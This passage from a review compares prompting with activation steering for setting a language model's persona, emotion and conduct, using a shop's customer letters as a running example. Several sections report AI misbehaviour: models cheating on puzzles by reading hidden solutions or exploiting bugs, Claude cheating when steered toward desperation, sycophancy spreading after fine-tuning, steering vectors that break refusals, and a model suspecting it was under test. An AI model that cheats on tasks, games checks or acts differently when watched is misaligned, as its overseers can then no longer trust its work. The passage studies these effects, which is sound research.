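The table doesn't show a consistent human stereotype, although Cao and colleagues see stereotypes in results like these. The white persona gave DeepSeek its best score and Qwen its worst. Seventeen of the 18 scores with a persona are below the score without one, which suggests that any persona might lower performance. The researchers added each persona in a short exchange before the task, but the baseline had no such exchange, and they didn't test a neutral persona like "a human".

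Their findings about gender are weaker still. GPT-4o mini did worse at household chores with a male persona, which they link to stereotypes about men. The scores on this task are all multiples of 2%, as they would be with 50 chores, so the model probably failed only three more chores with the male persona than at baseline.

Describing the user can also change results. Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, told two models about the developer they were helping, using 18 combinations of nationality, gender and experience. On average, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 1.5 percentage points fewer coding problems with a description than without one. GPT-OSS-120B solved more problems with every description, by between 3.4% and 5.7%. Stereotypes are unlikely to explain a gain for every nationality and gender, so the models may have responded to the presence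 of a description rather than its content.

Some tasks are less sensitive. In *From Single to Societal* (2025), the gap between the best and worst gender personas was 2.2% for Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on hard science questions, compared with 10.8% for a measure of trustworthiness. Large drops due to stereotypes are well documented for ChatGPT in 2023, but on later models the effects look more like the unpredictable shifts that names and favorite colors cause. The advice is still to leave out personal details that the task doesn't need.

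### Tracing a persona through the network

Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, looked for the parts of a model that make its answers change with the persona. They gave Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, pairs of prompts that differed in one word, such as "good student" and "bad student". They picked multiple-choice questions that the model got right with one word and wrong with the other.

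In activation patching, a researcher copies the activations of one component from the successful run into the failed run. If the right answer becomes more likely, that component must carry some of the persona's effect. Poonia and Jain measured this as

Δ = (change in the correct answer's logit) − (average change in the logits of A, B, C and D)

If patching raises the correct answer's logit by 0.5 and the average by 0.1, then Δ = 0.4.

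The feed-forward parts of the first three layers and the attention parts of layers 9 to 11 stood out. In the first layer, patching only the position of the persona word worked almost as well as patching every position. Poonia and Jain conclude that the early layers process the meaning of the persona word and that attention in the middle layers then uses that meaning to influence the answer.

The first half of this account was almost bound to be true, because the two prompts differ only at that word, so any difference has to start there. The finding about the middle layers is more informative. It also fits the fading of personas, since a persona that reaches the reply through attention should weaken when attention shifts to newer text. However, the persona effects here were tiny. The average probability of the right answer was about 0.3 percentage points lower with negative words such as "bad"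 than with positive ones, and no model in the study had more than three billion parameters.

### Building and using a persona vector

A vector added at every step doesn't depend on the model attending to a sentence from the start of the conversation, so its effect should fade less than an instruction's. Someone would need to test this over 100 rounds.

As Lu and colleagues recount, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 for traits such as sycophancy and the tendency to make things up. Pai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BILLY*, follow the same method for characters such as a creative professional and an environmentalist. For a calm customer-service agent, the steps would be:

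1. Write contrasting system prompts, some asking for a calm agent and others not.
2. Have the model answer the same questions under both kinds of prompt.
3. Have another model score every answer for calmness. Discard answers from the first group that don't sound calm, and answers from the second group that do.
4. For each remaining answer, average the residual stream over all its tokens. Then average over the answers in each group.
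5. Subtract the second group's average from the first group's, separately at each layer. The result at each layer is a candidate persona vector.

An emotion vector usually comes from texts the model reads, while a persona vector comes from answers the model writes in character. The scoring in step 3 makes sure that the two groups of answers differ in the trait, but they may also differ in other ways. If calm answers tend to be longer, the vector will partly represent length. And because the method starts from trait instructions and selects answers by how they read, it could produce a vector that makes the model sound agreeable but has little effect on what it does. The instructions in *The Personality Illusion* had the same weakness.

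Pai and colleagues steer with several traits at once by averaging the traits' vectors. Averaging (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives (0.5, 0.5), so each trait's vector is added at half its original size unless the engineer doubles the steering strength. The researchers added the average at layer 20 with α = 2. On a task that asks for examples, such as things that are square, this raised Llama 3.1-8B's originality score from 2.57 to 4.53 out of 5 and its detail score from 3.63 to 4.78. GPT-4o mini gave these scores, which don't measure whether the ideas would work.

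An engineer can also use the persona vector v to monitor the model. The engineer takes the activations h at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything, and computes h · v. With v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), the result is 2.0. A much higher result than usual on a sycophancy vector would be a reason to check the reply before sending it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists monitoring among the uses of persona vectors and notes that an engineer needs only a plain-language description of the trait to create one.

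Developers can use the same reading during training. Chen and colleagues used persona vectors to detect changes in character caused by further training, and proposed steering the model during training to prevent them. A developer could also screen the training data by running each example answer through the model and checking by hand the ones that score highest for an unwanted trait. For example, a shop that wanted to train a model on its old letters could use this method to find the ones that flattered customers.

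### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues looked for a direction that shows how far a model has moved from its usual character overall, which persona vectors for single traits don't show. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer 240 questions in each of their 275 roles, with five system prompts per role, for a total of 1,200 answers per role. They kept the answers that a judge model rated as in character and averaged the activations to get one or two vectors for each role.

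The direction along which these vectors differed most was nearly the same in all three models. Consultants, reviewers and evaluators were at one end, and ghosts, bards and tricksters were at the other. The default Assistant was almost at the very end of this direction, but somewhere in the middle on the others. The researchers therefore defined the Assistant Axis as

v = (average activations as the default Assistant) − (average of the vectors for fully played roles)

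Steering models away from the Assistant persona made them identify more with the roles they were given. When asked its name while playing a debugger, Qwen normally answered that it was Qwen. With some steering, it claimed to be Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. With more steering, it called itself C-17 and prayed to "the god of the code". An engineer who steers strongly to get a vivid character may also get this kind of invented biography.

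The axis seems to exist partly before post-training. When the researchers steered two models without post-training toward the Assistant end, the models more often described themselves as therapists or consultants and less often mentioned a religious purpose. This fits the view that post-training selects a character from those the model has already learned.

In a second analysis that used traits instead of roles, calm was at the Assistant's end, together with conscientious and methodical. A shop that wants calm letters therefore wants something close to the default character, so a persona may add little.

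### Conversations that move the model

Lu and colleagues tested when three models leave their usual Assistant character by having other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed close to that character when users wanted help with code or writing. They moved away from it when users talked about emotional problems, as in therapy, or pressed them about their own nature.

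The user's latest message mattered most. Its content explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply moved from the previous one. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the model near the Assistant persona. Messages in which users disclosed vulnerability or demanded that the model describe its experience moved it away. Unlike the fading that Li and colleagues attributed to attention, this kind of persona drift doesn't depend mainly on the length of the conversation.

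This may also explain why fictional characters faded fastest when users wanted practical help. Practical requests, such as asking for a recipe, keep a model near the Assistant or bring it back. For the same reason, "Draft a reply to this customer" is fairly safe for the shop, even if the complaint is emotional. A chatbot that talks directly to upset customers is at greater risk.

The further a model was from the Assistant during one reply, the more often it tended to give a harmful answer to the next question, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The axis is a useful but incomplete warning sign, because angels and demons were about equally far from the Assistant and the demons caused more harm.

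### Limiting the movement

Ordinary steering adds the same push whether or not the model has moved. Lu and colleagues instead used activation capping, which changes h only when it falls too far from the Assistant end:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v has length 1 and τ is the lowest position allowed. Take v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1) again, so h · v = 2. If τ is 1.5, the minimum is 0 and h stays the same. If τ is 3, the minimum is −1, so h becomes (2.6, 1.8) and its new position is 3.

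They set τ at the 25th percentile of the positions in their data, which is about where the average Assistant reply lies. This floor is high enough that the cap probably adjusts many ordinary replies too. The cap worked best when applied at several neighboring layers in the middle to late part of the network, 8 of 64 in Qwen and 16 of 80 in Llama.

With these settings, the models gave far fewer harmful answers under personas designed to produce them, and they scored about as well as before on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, math and emotional intelligence. Some settings slightly raised a few scores. The researchers chose the settings by trying many on these same tests, so the true loss in performance may be a little larger. None of the four benchmarks tests fiction or role-play, where the model is supposed to stop acting as the Assistant.

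They also replayed whole conversations with the cap on. In one, a user became convinced they had discovered a new kind of mind in Qwen and mentioned that their relatives were worried. Without the cap, Qwen called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind", but with the cap it hedged and encouraged healthier behavior. In others, a lonely user withdrew from other people. The uncapped model encouraged this, while the capped model remained supportive but suggested talking to someone else.

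These are only a few examples, and the users were either models or people playing a role. The three models tested were not among the most capable of their time, and none reasoned before answering. The study does not show whether a cap would work as well on a current frontier model.

### Predicting how far a trained character spreads

A developer can also set a character by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples. The character may then appear in situations the examples didn't cover. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, tested whether it is possible to predict how far the character spreads. They trained five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers about a single subject, such as medicine, and then asked the models about other subjects.

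The two rates turned out to follow a simple rule:

Φ⁻¹(rate on other subject) ≈ a + b · Φ⁻¹(rate on trained subject)

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Suppose a is −0.8 and b is 0.6. If a model gives unsafe answers to 84% of medical questions, its position for the other subject would be −0.8 + 0.6 × 1 = −0.2, which converts back to about 42% unsafe answers. If the medical rate were 50%, the other rate would be about 21%.

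For each pair of subjects, roughly the same line fitted all five models. To test this, the researchers fitted the line to four models and used it to predict the fifth. The predictions typically explained 94% of the variation for sycophancy and 67% for unsafe answers. Some models didn't fit well. For example, when the models were trained on extreme sports and asked medical questions, b was 0.16 for OLMo-3-7B and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the others.

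Sycophancy spread almost completely, occurring at about the same rate on every subject. A shop that trains its model on letters that agree with whatever the customer says should expect the model to agree just as readily in other kinds of work.

Common ways of making training gentler, such as a lower learning rate or fewer rounds, mostly moved a model along the line. The trait spread less only because the model had learned it less well. Training only the last three layers, however, changed the line for unsafe answers. For spread from medicine to home repairs, b was 0.37, compared with 0.63 when the researchers trained only the first three layers. Training only the last three layers made almost no difference for sycophancy.

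The researchers also tried steering an untrained Qwen model toward unsafe answers, one layer at a time. Steering the middle layers had the strongest effect, and steering later layers didn't limit the behavior to one subject. An engineer therefore can't infer which layer to steer from knowing which layers to train.

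## Prompting and steering compared on the same tasks

On the same task, a plain instruction usually controls tone and character better than an ordinary steering vector and spoils fewer answers. Newer steering methods match prompting on some tests and narrowly beat it on others, mostly by copying what a prompt does to the activations. Hardly any studies compare the two methods fairly on reasoning or cheating.

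In these tests, "prompting" usually means stating the desired result, as in "Always reply in anger", and sometimes means giving a persona instruction. It seldom means an emotional prompt, and none of the studies below compares "This is very important to my career" with a steering vector.

### Six emotions on two models

In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had models react to everyday events with anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise or disgust. Each method produced 2,880 replies, one per emotion for each of 480 test events. For prompting, the system prompt named the emotion and limited the reply to two sentences. For steering, they removed the emotion from the system prompt and added an emotion vector at the last token of the user's message, in layers 11 to 20. They had computed the vectors from replies in which prompting had worked.

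They also tried a method they call circuit modulation, which adjusts individual neurons and attention heads. It works like this:

1. For each neuron in the feed-forward layers, multiply its activation by how far its output points along the emotion vector. If the vector is (0.6, 0.8), a neuron with activation 3 and output (0.2, 0.1) contributes 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. A neuron with activation 5 and output (0.8, −0.6) contributes nothing, because its output is at right angles to the vector.
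2. Switch off each attention head in turn and measure how much the activations then move back along the emotion vector.
3. Nudge each attention and feed-forward block slightly, and measure how much the model's final state moves toward the emotion. Take more neurons or heads from the blocks with the most influence. Llama-3.2-3B has 56 blocks, and the researchers chose 560 components in total.
4. At the last token of the prompt, add to each chosen component the average amount by which its activation for this emotion differs from its average over all six.

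The researchers used GPT-4o mini to judge whether the style of each reply matched the target emotion, and they checked its judgments by hand. The table shows the percentage of replies that matched.

| Emotion | Llama, prompt | Llama, vector | Llama, circuit | Qwen, prompt | Qwen, vector | Qwen, circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 100.0 | 93.3 | 98.1 | 95.8 | 0.6 | 18.3 |
| Sadness | 99.8 | 96.0 | 100.0 | 87.3 | 4.9 | 56.7 |
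| Happiness | 97.5 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 90.8 | 93.3 | 86.7 |
| Fear | 99.6 | 96.9 | 100.0 | 93.5 | 0.0 | 40.6 |
| Surprise | 97.5 | 67.7 | 100.0 | 94.2 | 92.6 | 94.8 |
| Disgust | 99.4 | 93.8 | 100.0 | 88.3 | 3.7 | 100.0 |
| Average | 98.96 | 91.2 | 99.65 | 91.7 | 32.5 | 66.2 |

Wang and colleagues present the 99.65% match rate for Llama-3.2-3B as a win over prompting, but the difference is 20 matching replies out of 2,880. Of the 30 replies on which prompting failed, 24 were supposed to express happiness or surprise. The instruction "Always reply in surprise" is oddly worded, and a slightly better one might have eliminated the difference.

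On Qwen2.5-7B, circuit modulation did much worse than prompting even at double strength, and the ordinary vector failed almost completely for four emotions. Wang and colleagues suspect that safety training makes Qwen resist negative emotions. This can't be the whole explanation, since the same model replied angrily 96% of the time when instructed to in the system prompt. Steering may also have contributed little to the high scores for happiness and surprise. The results table has no row for an unsteered Qwen, and an assistant's ordinary reply to good news could easily pass as happy.

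The circuit results on Qwen also depended on whether the event was good or bad. The method produced sadness after 96% of bad events but only 32% of good ones, and happiness after all the good events but only 60% of the bad ones. This would be a problem for the shop, which wants a calm letter in a situation that invites a different tone.

A yes-or-no judgment of style also leaves out how strong the emotion was and whether the reply made sense.

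### A better-tuned comparison

Wang and colleagues' vector might have failed on Qwen because they chose the wrong layers or strength. Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025) gave steering a fairer test in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*. They computed vectors for Llama-3-8B in five ways, chose the layer and strength using one set of questions, and tested the vectors on another.

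On the emotion tasks, a plain instruction succeeded in 69% of replies and the best vector method in 53%. On tasks that asked for a particular AI persona, the figures were 86% and 59%. The best vector method also differed between kinds of task, so an engineer would have to search again for each new goal.

The researchers got their best overall results by keeping the instruction in the prompt and increasing the model's attention to it. They added a constant B to the attention scores of the instruction's tokens, which multiplies their weight by e^B before the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. If the instruction would normally get 10% of the attention and the multiplier is 5, its share rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9), or about 36%. This raised success to 88% on the emotion tasks and 93% on the persona tasks. Li and colleagues used a similar idea to stop personas from fading.

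Too much attention to the instruction also causes problems. SpotLight, a competing method that guarantees the instruction a minimum share of the model's attention, scored 93% on the emotion tasks. But at a high setting, the model answered a question about how to define art by describing its own sadness and never mentioned art.

Vectors clearly beat plain instructions only on jailbreak tasks, where the goal was to get the model to comply with harmful requests. The instruction never worked, while one vector method worked 66% of the time and a random vector worked 83% of the time. So the vectors probably succeeded by disrupting the model's refusals, regardless of the concept they were meant to represent.

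### Traits, pirates and Marie Curie

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared persona instructions with steering on 50 behaviors in Llama 3.1 8B. The prompt was "You are", followed by a description and a question. For steering, they built a persona vector for each behavior in the usual way, from 200 contrasting examples, and added it at layer 15. GPT-4.1 scored how strongly each answer showed the behavior, from 0 to 100.

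| Kind of behavior | Persona instruction | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as agreeableness | 87.9 | 90.8 |
| Misaligned behavior, such as deception | 69.4 | 71.3 |
| Archetypes, such as a pirate or a vegan advocate | 88.7 | 67.1 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 89.1 | 51.4 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift a disposition but can't supply the knowledge needed to play a particular person. This is plausible because the model can attend to the name "Marie Curie" in a prompt whenever a fact about her is relevant, whereas a single vector has to encode everything about her at once.

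Their own experiments on steering strength don't fit the theory so well, though. When they tried strengths from 1 to 20, archetypes reached some of the highest peak scores and personality traits peaked lower, the reverse of the order in the table. They also steered at only one layer and acknowledge that other layers might suit other behaviors. The safer conclusion is that this vector, at this layer, was a poor way to imitate Marie Curie.

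The scores for personality and misaligned behavior are too close to show which method is better, and they don't measure whether the answers are relevant or coherent. An answer that sounds agreeable but ignores the question isn't useful. On average, steering cut relevance to 44.0, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for prompting with two different models. Coherence fell from about 88 to 49.3. These averages seem to include steering strengths that nobody would choose in practice, so a well-tuned vector would probably reduce relevance and coherence less.

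As steering got stronger, expression of the behavior followed an inverted U, peaking at a low or moderate strength and then falling as the text broke down, while relevance and coherence fell throughout. Bas and Novak found that the distance between positive and negative examples did not predict how well a behavior would steer (correlation −0.045). More examples did help, because they produced a vector that could be applied more strongly before the text broke down.

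### AxBench, where prompting led

*AxBench* (2025), the best-known comparison, covers a much wider range of targets. It tests whether a method can work a given concept into a model's answers. The concepts come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's activations as a long list of features, most of which are zero for any given text. Researchers hoped these features would make good steering vectors.

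A language model grades each answer from 0 to 2 on whether the concept is present, whether the text is fluent and whether it answers the request. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three grades:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/fluency + 1/relevance)

Grades of 2, 1 and 1 give a score of 3/(0.5 + 1 + 1) = 1.2. If any grade is 0, the score is 0. A method therefore can't score well by producing nonsense that contains the concept, as it could on a test that graded only the concept.

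Prompting won easily in the original results, which covered 500 concepts in each of two Gemma models. It scored 0.73 on the 2-billion-parameter model and 1.08 on the 9-billion-parameter model. A vector computed as a difference of averages, like most of the vectors in the earlier sections, scored 0.18 and 0.32. The sparse autoencoder's features scored 0.15 and 0.19.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that the benchmark was unfair to sparse autoencoders. When they used labeled examples to choose and label the features, steering came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute. This was a large improvement, but LoRA had scored only 0.64 and 0.60. The result therefore moves sparse autoencoders out of last place but doesn't show that they beat a prompt.

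Other methods did score higher than prompting. HyperSteer, which trains a separate network to generate an intervention for each request, barely did so, with scores of 0.74 and 1.09. Heyman and Vandeputte studied how prompts work and used what they learned to build the method with the highest scores so far, 0.87 and 1.12.

### Imitating a prompt token by token

Heyman and Vandeputte had measured how unevenly an instruction affects different tokens, and this unevenness suggests why an ordinary vector does so badly. Suppose an instruction to flatter the customer produces a push of 4 at the token that determines whether the letter agrees with the customer, and 0 at the next nine. A constant push of 0.4 has the same average but is too weak at the token that matters. Raising the constant push to 4 makes it strong enough there but also distorts the nine tokens that needed no change, and the text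 starts to become incoherent.

Their method lets the activations at each token set the size of the push:

h ← h + α · λ(h) · v, where λ(h) = max(0, h · w + b)

The vector v gives the direction of the push, while the vector w and the number b determine where it applies and how strongly. With w = (0.5, −0.5) and b = 0, a token with h = (2, 1) gets λ = 0.5, so the push is half of αv. A token with h = (1, 2) gives h · w = −0.5, so λ is 0 and there is no push.

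Training v, w and b starts with answers that the model wrote under an instruction, usually filtered to those that show the trait and make sense. It then adjusts v, w and b until steering without the instruction produces nearly the same activations as the instruction did. Because failed answers are left out, the trained steering can in principle work more reliably than the prompt it copies.

The comparison covered evil, sycophancy and hallucination, three traits from the persona-vector research. Stronger steering makes text less coherent, so the methods were compared at the level of coherence that prompting achieved. The table shows how strongly the answers expressed the traits, out of 100.

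| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Difference of averages, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Constant vector trained to imitate the prompt, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Token-by-token push, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Constant vector trained to imitate the prompt, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Token-by-token push, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

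Varying the steering from token to token added 9 to 25 points at a single layer but made little difference across all layers, where the constant vector did better on the smaller Llama. Most of the improvement over an ordinary vector therefore came from training the vector to imitate the prompt and from steering every layer. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that later layers can partly redistribute uniform steering to the tokens that need it.

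In the smaller Llama, from layer 10 onward, steering reproduced the original instruction's activations more closely than a reworded instruction with the same meaning did.

Steering beat the prompt by a wide margin only on Qwen. Developers train models to avoid all three traits, so models may follow an instruction to be evil less readily than one to be calm. These results don't show that the shop would gain anything from steering.

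Prompting still did better than steering on some ordinary instructions, such as rules about format. Gemma-2-9B followed 72% of them with the best steering method and 86% with prompting. The two methods were much closer on three smaller models. Part of the gap is an artifact of rules that contain a number, such as how many sections to write, because a vector for "sections" can't encode the number. Without those rules, one version of the steering method beat prompting on three of the four models.

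Combining prompting and steering worked best. Adding token-by-token steering at one layer to the written instruction raised the share of rules followed by 7 to 24 points over the instruction alone. On Mistral-7B, the share rose from 62% to 86%, while coherence fell by 6 points. Coherence fell by less on the other models.

On AxBench, the gain over prompting came from answers that expressed the concept more strongly. On the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, the answers also became noticeably less relevant to the question.

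### Setting how strong an emotion is

A common argument for steering is that α can be adjusted continuously, whereas words come in steps. But prompts can also include numbers, and Choudhury, Kumar and Martin (2025) tested whether this works in *Evaluating Human-LLM Representation Alignment*. They wanted to generate emotional sentences for people who communicate through a device. They described the target emotion in several ways, including a word ("Angry"), levels ("High Valence, High Arousal, Low Dominance") and numbers ("Valence: -2.0, Arousal: 3.0, Dominance: 4.0"). People then chose the sentence that fitted best and rated how well it conveyed the emotion.

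Sun, Li and colleagues cite this work as evidence that numbers are often less effective than words and that models tend to be insensitive to numbers. The human raters may also partly explain the result, since few people know what a dominance of 4.0 sounds like. In either case, "calm" is a better first choice than "arousal: −3" for a business that wants a calmer letter.

Prompting did better in Sun and colleagues' own comparison. They asked for story continuations with particular levels of valence, arousal and dominance, and used a separate model to measure those levels in the output. With prompts, the correlation between target and measured levels was 0.94 for valence, 0.90 for arousal and 0.78 for dominance. With their steering method, it was 0.98, 0.98 and 0.92. Steering was better on every scale, especially dominance, but the 0.94 correlation for valence suggests that the model was also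 responding to the prompts.

A correlation also doesn't measure how far a prompt moves the tone of a story. If the tone moved from −0.1 to +0.1 in perfect proportion to targets from −10 to +10, the correlation would be 1. The measuring model is another weakness, because its scores for arousal and dominance correlated with people's ratings at only 0.55 and 0.51.

Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, used human raters instead. They built six style vectors, much like the emotion vectors described earlier, from the GoEmotions dataset and added them at every layer of a Llama 3 model, at eight strengths from 0 to 0.35. Then 190 people rated the texts from 0 to 7 for each emotion and for how easy they were to understand.

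Perceived disgust rose from 0.75 without steering to 4.86 at full strength, and fear from 0.85 to 4.80. Anger rose from 0.91 to 3.10 and sadness from 1.35 to 3.54. Joy reached 4.63 and then fell at the last step. Surprise didn't increase, and it was also the emotion for which Wang and colleagues' vector worked worst on Llama.

For five emotions, raising α generally increased the emotion that readers noticed in the text. But the texts stayed clear only up to a strength of about 0.15 and then became harder to understand, so much of the increase in emotion came at strengths that also made the writing worse.

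Steering also increased more than one emotion at a time. People who read text steered toward anger saw more disgust and sadness in it too, while the software that scored the same texts tended to detect only one emotion. Average human and software ratings rose together for most emotions, but the software ratings overstated how cleanly steering separates them.

The experiment had no prompting condition, so we don't know whether prompting for "slightly angry", "angry" and "furious" would have produced texts that readers found less graded or less clear than the steered ones. Someone choosing between the methods would want that comparison, and it would be easy to run. The six emotions also didn't include calm, and Sun, Yan and colleagues' axis worked worst at lowering arousal.

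### Emotion steering on reasoning, safety and agents

Sun, Li and colleagues looked beyond tone and tested whether steering an emotion improves a model's performance on tasks. Their method, E-STEER, uses a sparse autoencoder at layer 17 of Qwen3-8B. They gave the model the same tasks with different emotion labels, found the features that changed most, and kept those that changed consistently. This gave them separate sets of features for valence, arousal and dominance. To steer the model, they strengthened or weakened the features in a set and added the resulting change to the residual stream, scaled to the length of the activations there.

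On logic, code and math problems, accuracy was highest at mild settings of valence, arousal and dominance, and fell toward the extremes of each scale. Compared with neutral, the best setting improved accuracy by 3.4% on average for valence, 4.7% for arousal and up to 14.5% for dominance. These are relative gains. In one run on logic problems, for example, accuracy rose from 57.5% to 60.7%.

The best settings for safety were different. On harmful requests, lowering valence to −3 cut the risk of an unsafe answer by 53%, and raising dominance to +6 cut it by 68%. At high dominance, however, the model often gave a generic refusal. All the requests were meant to be harmful, so this test couldn't measure whether the model had also become too cautious with harmless ones, as Llama did when Sun, Yan and colleagues lowered its arousal.

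They also built an agent with separate parts for planning, deciding and carrying out steps. Its overall success rate rose by a relative 16% with slightly lower valence, 17% with slightly higher arousal and 28% with slightly higher dominance. The planning part responded strongly, and the part that carried out the steps changed least, presumably because it mostly called tools.

None of these gains was measured against a prompting baseline. The only comparison with prompts was on the tone of stories. Nobody knows whether an instruction such as "Be confident, and check your plan before acting" would have helped the agent as much or more.

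The best settings were also picked using the same test results that measure their gains, which is the same problem as with the best of eleven sentences. With six settings besides neutral and, say, 500 questions for each, luck alone could put the best one up to about 2.8 points ahead of neutral on average. The 3.2-point gain on logic problems is too small to rule out luck.

However, the curves had similar shapes on a second group of datasets and with random sampling turned on. On another model, gpt-oss-20B, performance again peaked at a valence setting of +3, where accuracy on logic problems rose from 54.5% to 57.1%. The repeats best support the general shape of the curves, especially the poor performance at strongly negative settings. Much of that poor performance may come from the model failing to produce a readable answer within the length limit, which happened more often at negative valence.

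Sun and colleagues link the inverted U to an old finding in psychology that people perform best at moderate arousal. Any intervention that damages a model at both extremes would also produce this curve, and Bas and Novak found an inverted U for traits unrelated to arousal.

To check that the emotion features mattered, they steered with random features on the logic problems. Along the valence scale, the gap between the highest and lowest accuracy was 34.1% of the average with the emotion features, 6.6% with half of them replaced by random ones, and 3.4% with only random features. This is good evidence that the emotion features have an effect that random ones don't. It is weaker evidence that they improve accuracy, because most of the 34.1% comes from how badly the worst settings did, and the average gain from valence is about the same size as the 3.4% gap from random features.

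In *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) steered small models with emotion vectors while they made choices in games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Random vectors changed the choices just as much. In Qwen2.5-3B, for example, the average shift was 29.7% of the possible range with emotion vectors and 30.5% with random ones. Emotion vectors did move choices slightly toward what people do when they feel that emotion, while random vectors on average didn't. But this effect varied between models, and in some games emotion vectors moved choices in the opposite direction. A large change in behavior under an emotion vector is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the emotion caused it.

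### Whether pressure in a prompt leads to cheating

The most worrying result from steering is that pushing Claude toward desperation made it cheat. If prompts could do the same, an anxious line in a prompt would be a safety problem, and a soothing one might be an easy fix. No study seems to have tested both calming or pressuring words and the matching steering vectors on the same capable model and the same cheating tasks. The nearest evidence comes from tests that use only prompts, and from one very small test that uses both.

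In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) tested five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and a sliding puzzle. The models could also browse a set of files, where the researchers had hidden the solution and a bug in the game's code. A program recorded whenever a model read the solution or exploited the bug, so the result didn't depend on the model's own account.

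The prompts applied three levels of stress. The lowest told the model to win the game. The next told it that it would be rewarded for winning and punished for losing. The highest told it that its existence depended on winning and that it would be replaced if it failed. Stress made little difference to cheating overall, though Claude and Gemini cheated less when the stakes were higher.

Plain rules worked better. All five models cheated less when the prompt told them to follow the rules, and less again when it forbade hacking, though that didn't eliminate cheating. Most of the models also cheated more on harder puzzles. This fits the pattern in Claude, where activation of the "desperate" vector rose after repeated failures, but it would also fit a model that simply tries another method when the honest one fails.

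These results count against the idea that a threat in a prompt has the same effect as steering toward desperation, but they don't settle it. Each model played only 30 games at each level of stress, and the puzzles could be solved honestly, unlike the coding tasks on which Claude cheated. The researchers didn't measure activations, so the threats may not have produced anything like the state that steering did. The models might also have behaved better because the prompts about their replacement looked like a test.

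Only Usman used both methods. In a second run of the impossible coding tasks, with a slightly larger model, Qwen 3.5 2B, 15 of 20 replies to the calm message stated that the task was impossible, compared with 2 of 20 to the pressure message. Phrases that suggest a shortcut appeared in 1 reply to the calm message and 7 to the pressure message. As before, the pressure message also permitted a shortcut.

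Usman then computed a vector from the difference between replies to the two messages. He added it at the last layer while the models answered four questions, each with an honest and a shortcut option. In the 2B model, steering toward pressure raised the probability of the shortcut from 51.8% to 58.7%, and steering toward calm lowered it to 44.8%. In the 0.8B model, steering toward pressure instead lowered the probability from 15.8% to 11.8%, and steering toward calm raised it to 27.2%. Four questions are too few to explain this reversal or to trust either result. The vector may also represent permission more than pressure.

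Usman found that, of the seven non-calm messages, the urgent one changed the small model's activations the most and the pressure message changed them the least. But the pressure message produced far more shortcut phrases than the urgent one. A researcher who measured only the size of the internal change would have picked the wrong message as the dangerous one, so a better test would also measure the model's output.

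The wording of such tests also needs care because it can suggest the answer. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), a study of reward hacking, 13 models chose three candies later over one now. All 13 switched when told that they were under pressure and did not want to wait, but telling a model that it does not want to wait more or less dictates its answer. In another part of the study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked whether a question was connected to the researchers' "reward hacking paper".

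A proper comparison would use one model, one set of tasks that tempt it to cheat, and messages that differ only in emotion. Researchers would measure how far each message moved the model's activations along the "desperate" and "calm" vectors, then steer the model by the same amount without the message. If a message moved the activations but cheating didn't rise, the vectors would matter less in ordinary use than the steering results suggest. If steering by that amount raised cheating as much as the message did, the vectors would explain the effect well. Until someone runs this comparison, a business that adds "stay calm" to its system prompt can expect calmer text, but it has no good evidence that the text will be more honest.

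## Choosing a method and checking that it worked

It is usually best to start with a plain instruction that describes the desired result. A persona or emotional sentence is worth keeping only if it does better than that instruction on held-out data, and steering is worth the effort only when prompting has failed or someone needs a kind of control that prompting doesn't provide. Showing that any of these methods worked usually takes more test questions than people expect.

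### What to try, and in what order

The shop should first choose whether to improve correct answers, tone or conduct, and require that the other two not get worse. Anthropic's *Define success criteria and build evaluations* similarly recommends specific, measurable criteria, usually several at once.

If the letters get facts wrong, the shop should put the refund policy and the delivery record in the prompt before it tries changing the tone or role. Some problems don't need a new prompt. Anthropic's *Prompt engineering overview* gives the example of a slow or expensive application, which may be easier to fix by switching models.

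The shop should next check what access it has to the model, because a hosted service normally rules out steering. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* also tells developers to remove the settings for temperature and token probabilities when reasoning is on, and GPT-6 Astra can't run with reasoning off. The guide describes "mid-turn steering", but this means sending the model new written instructions while it works. If the shop runs an open model for steering, it should compare the steered model with the best hosted model it could prompt instead, because moving to a weaker model might lose more than steering gains.

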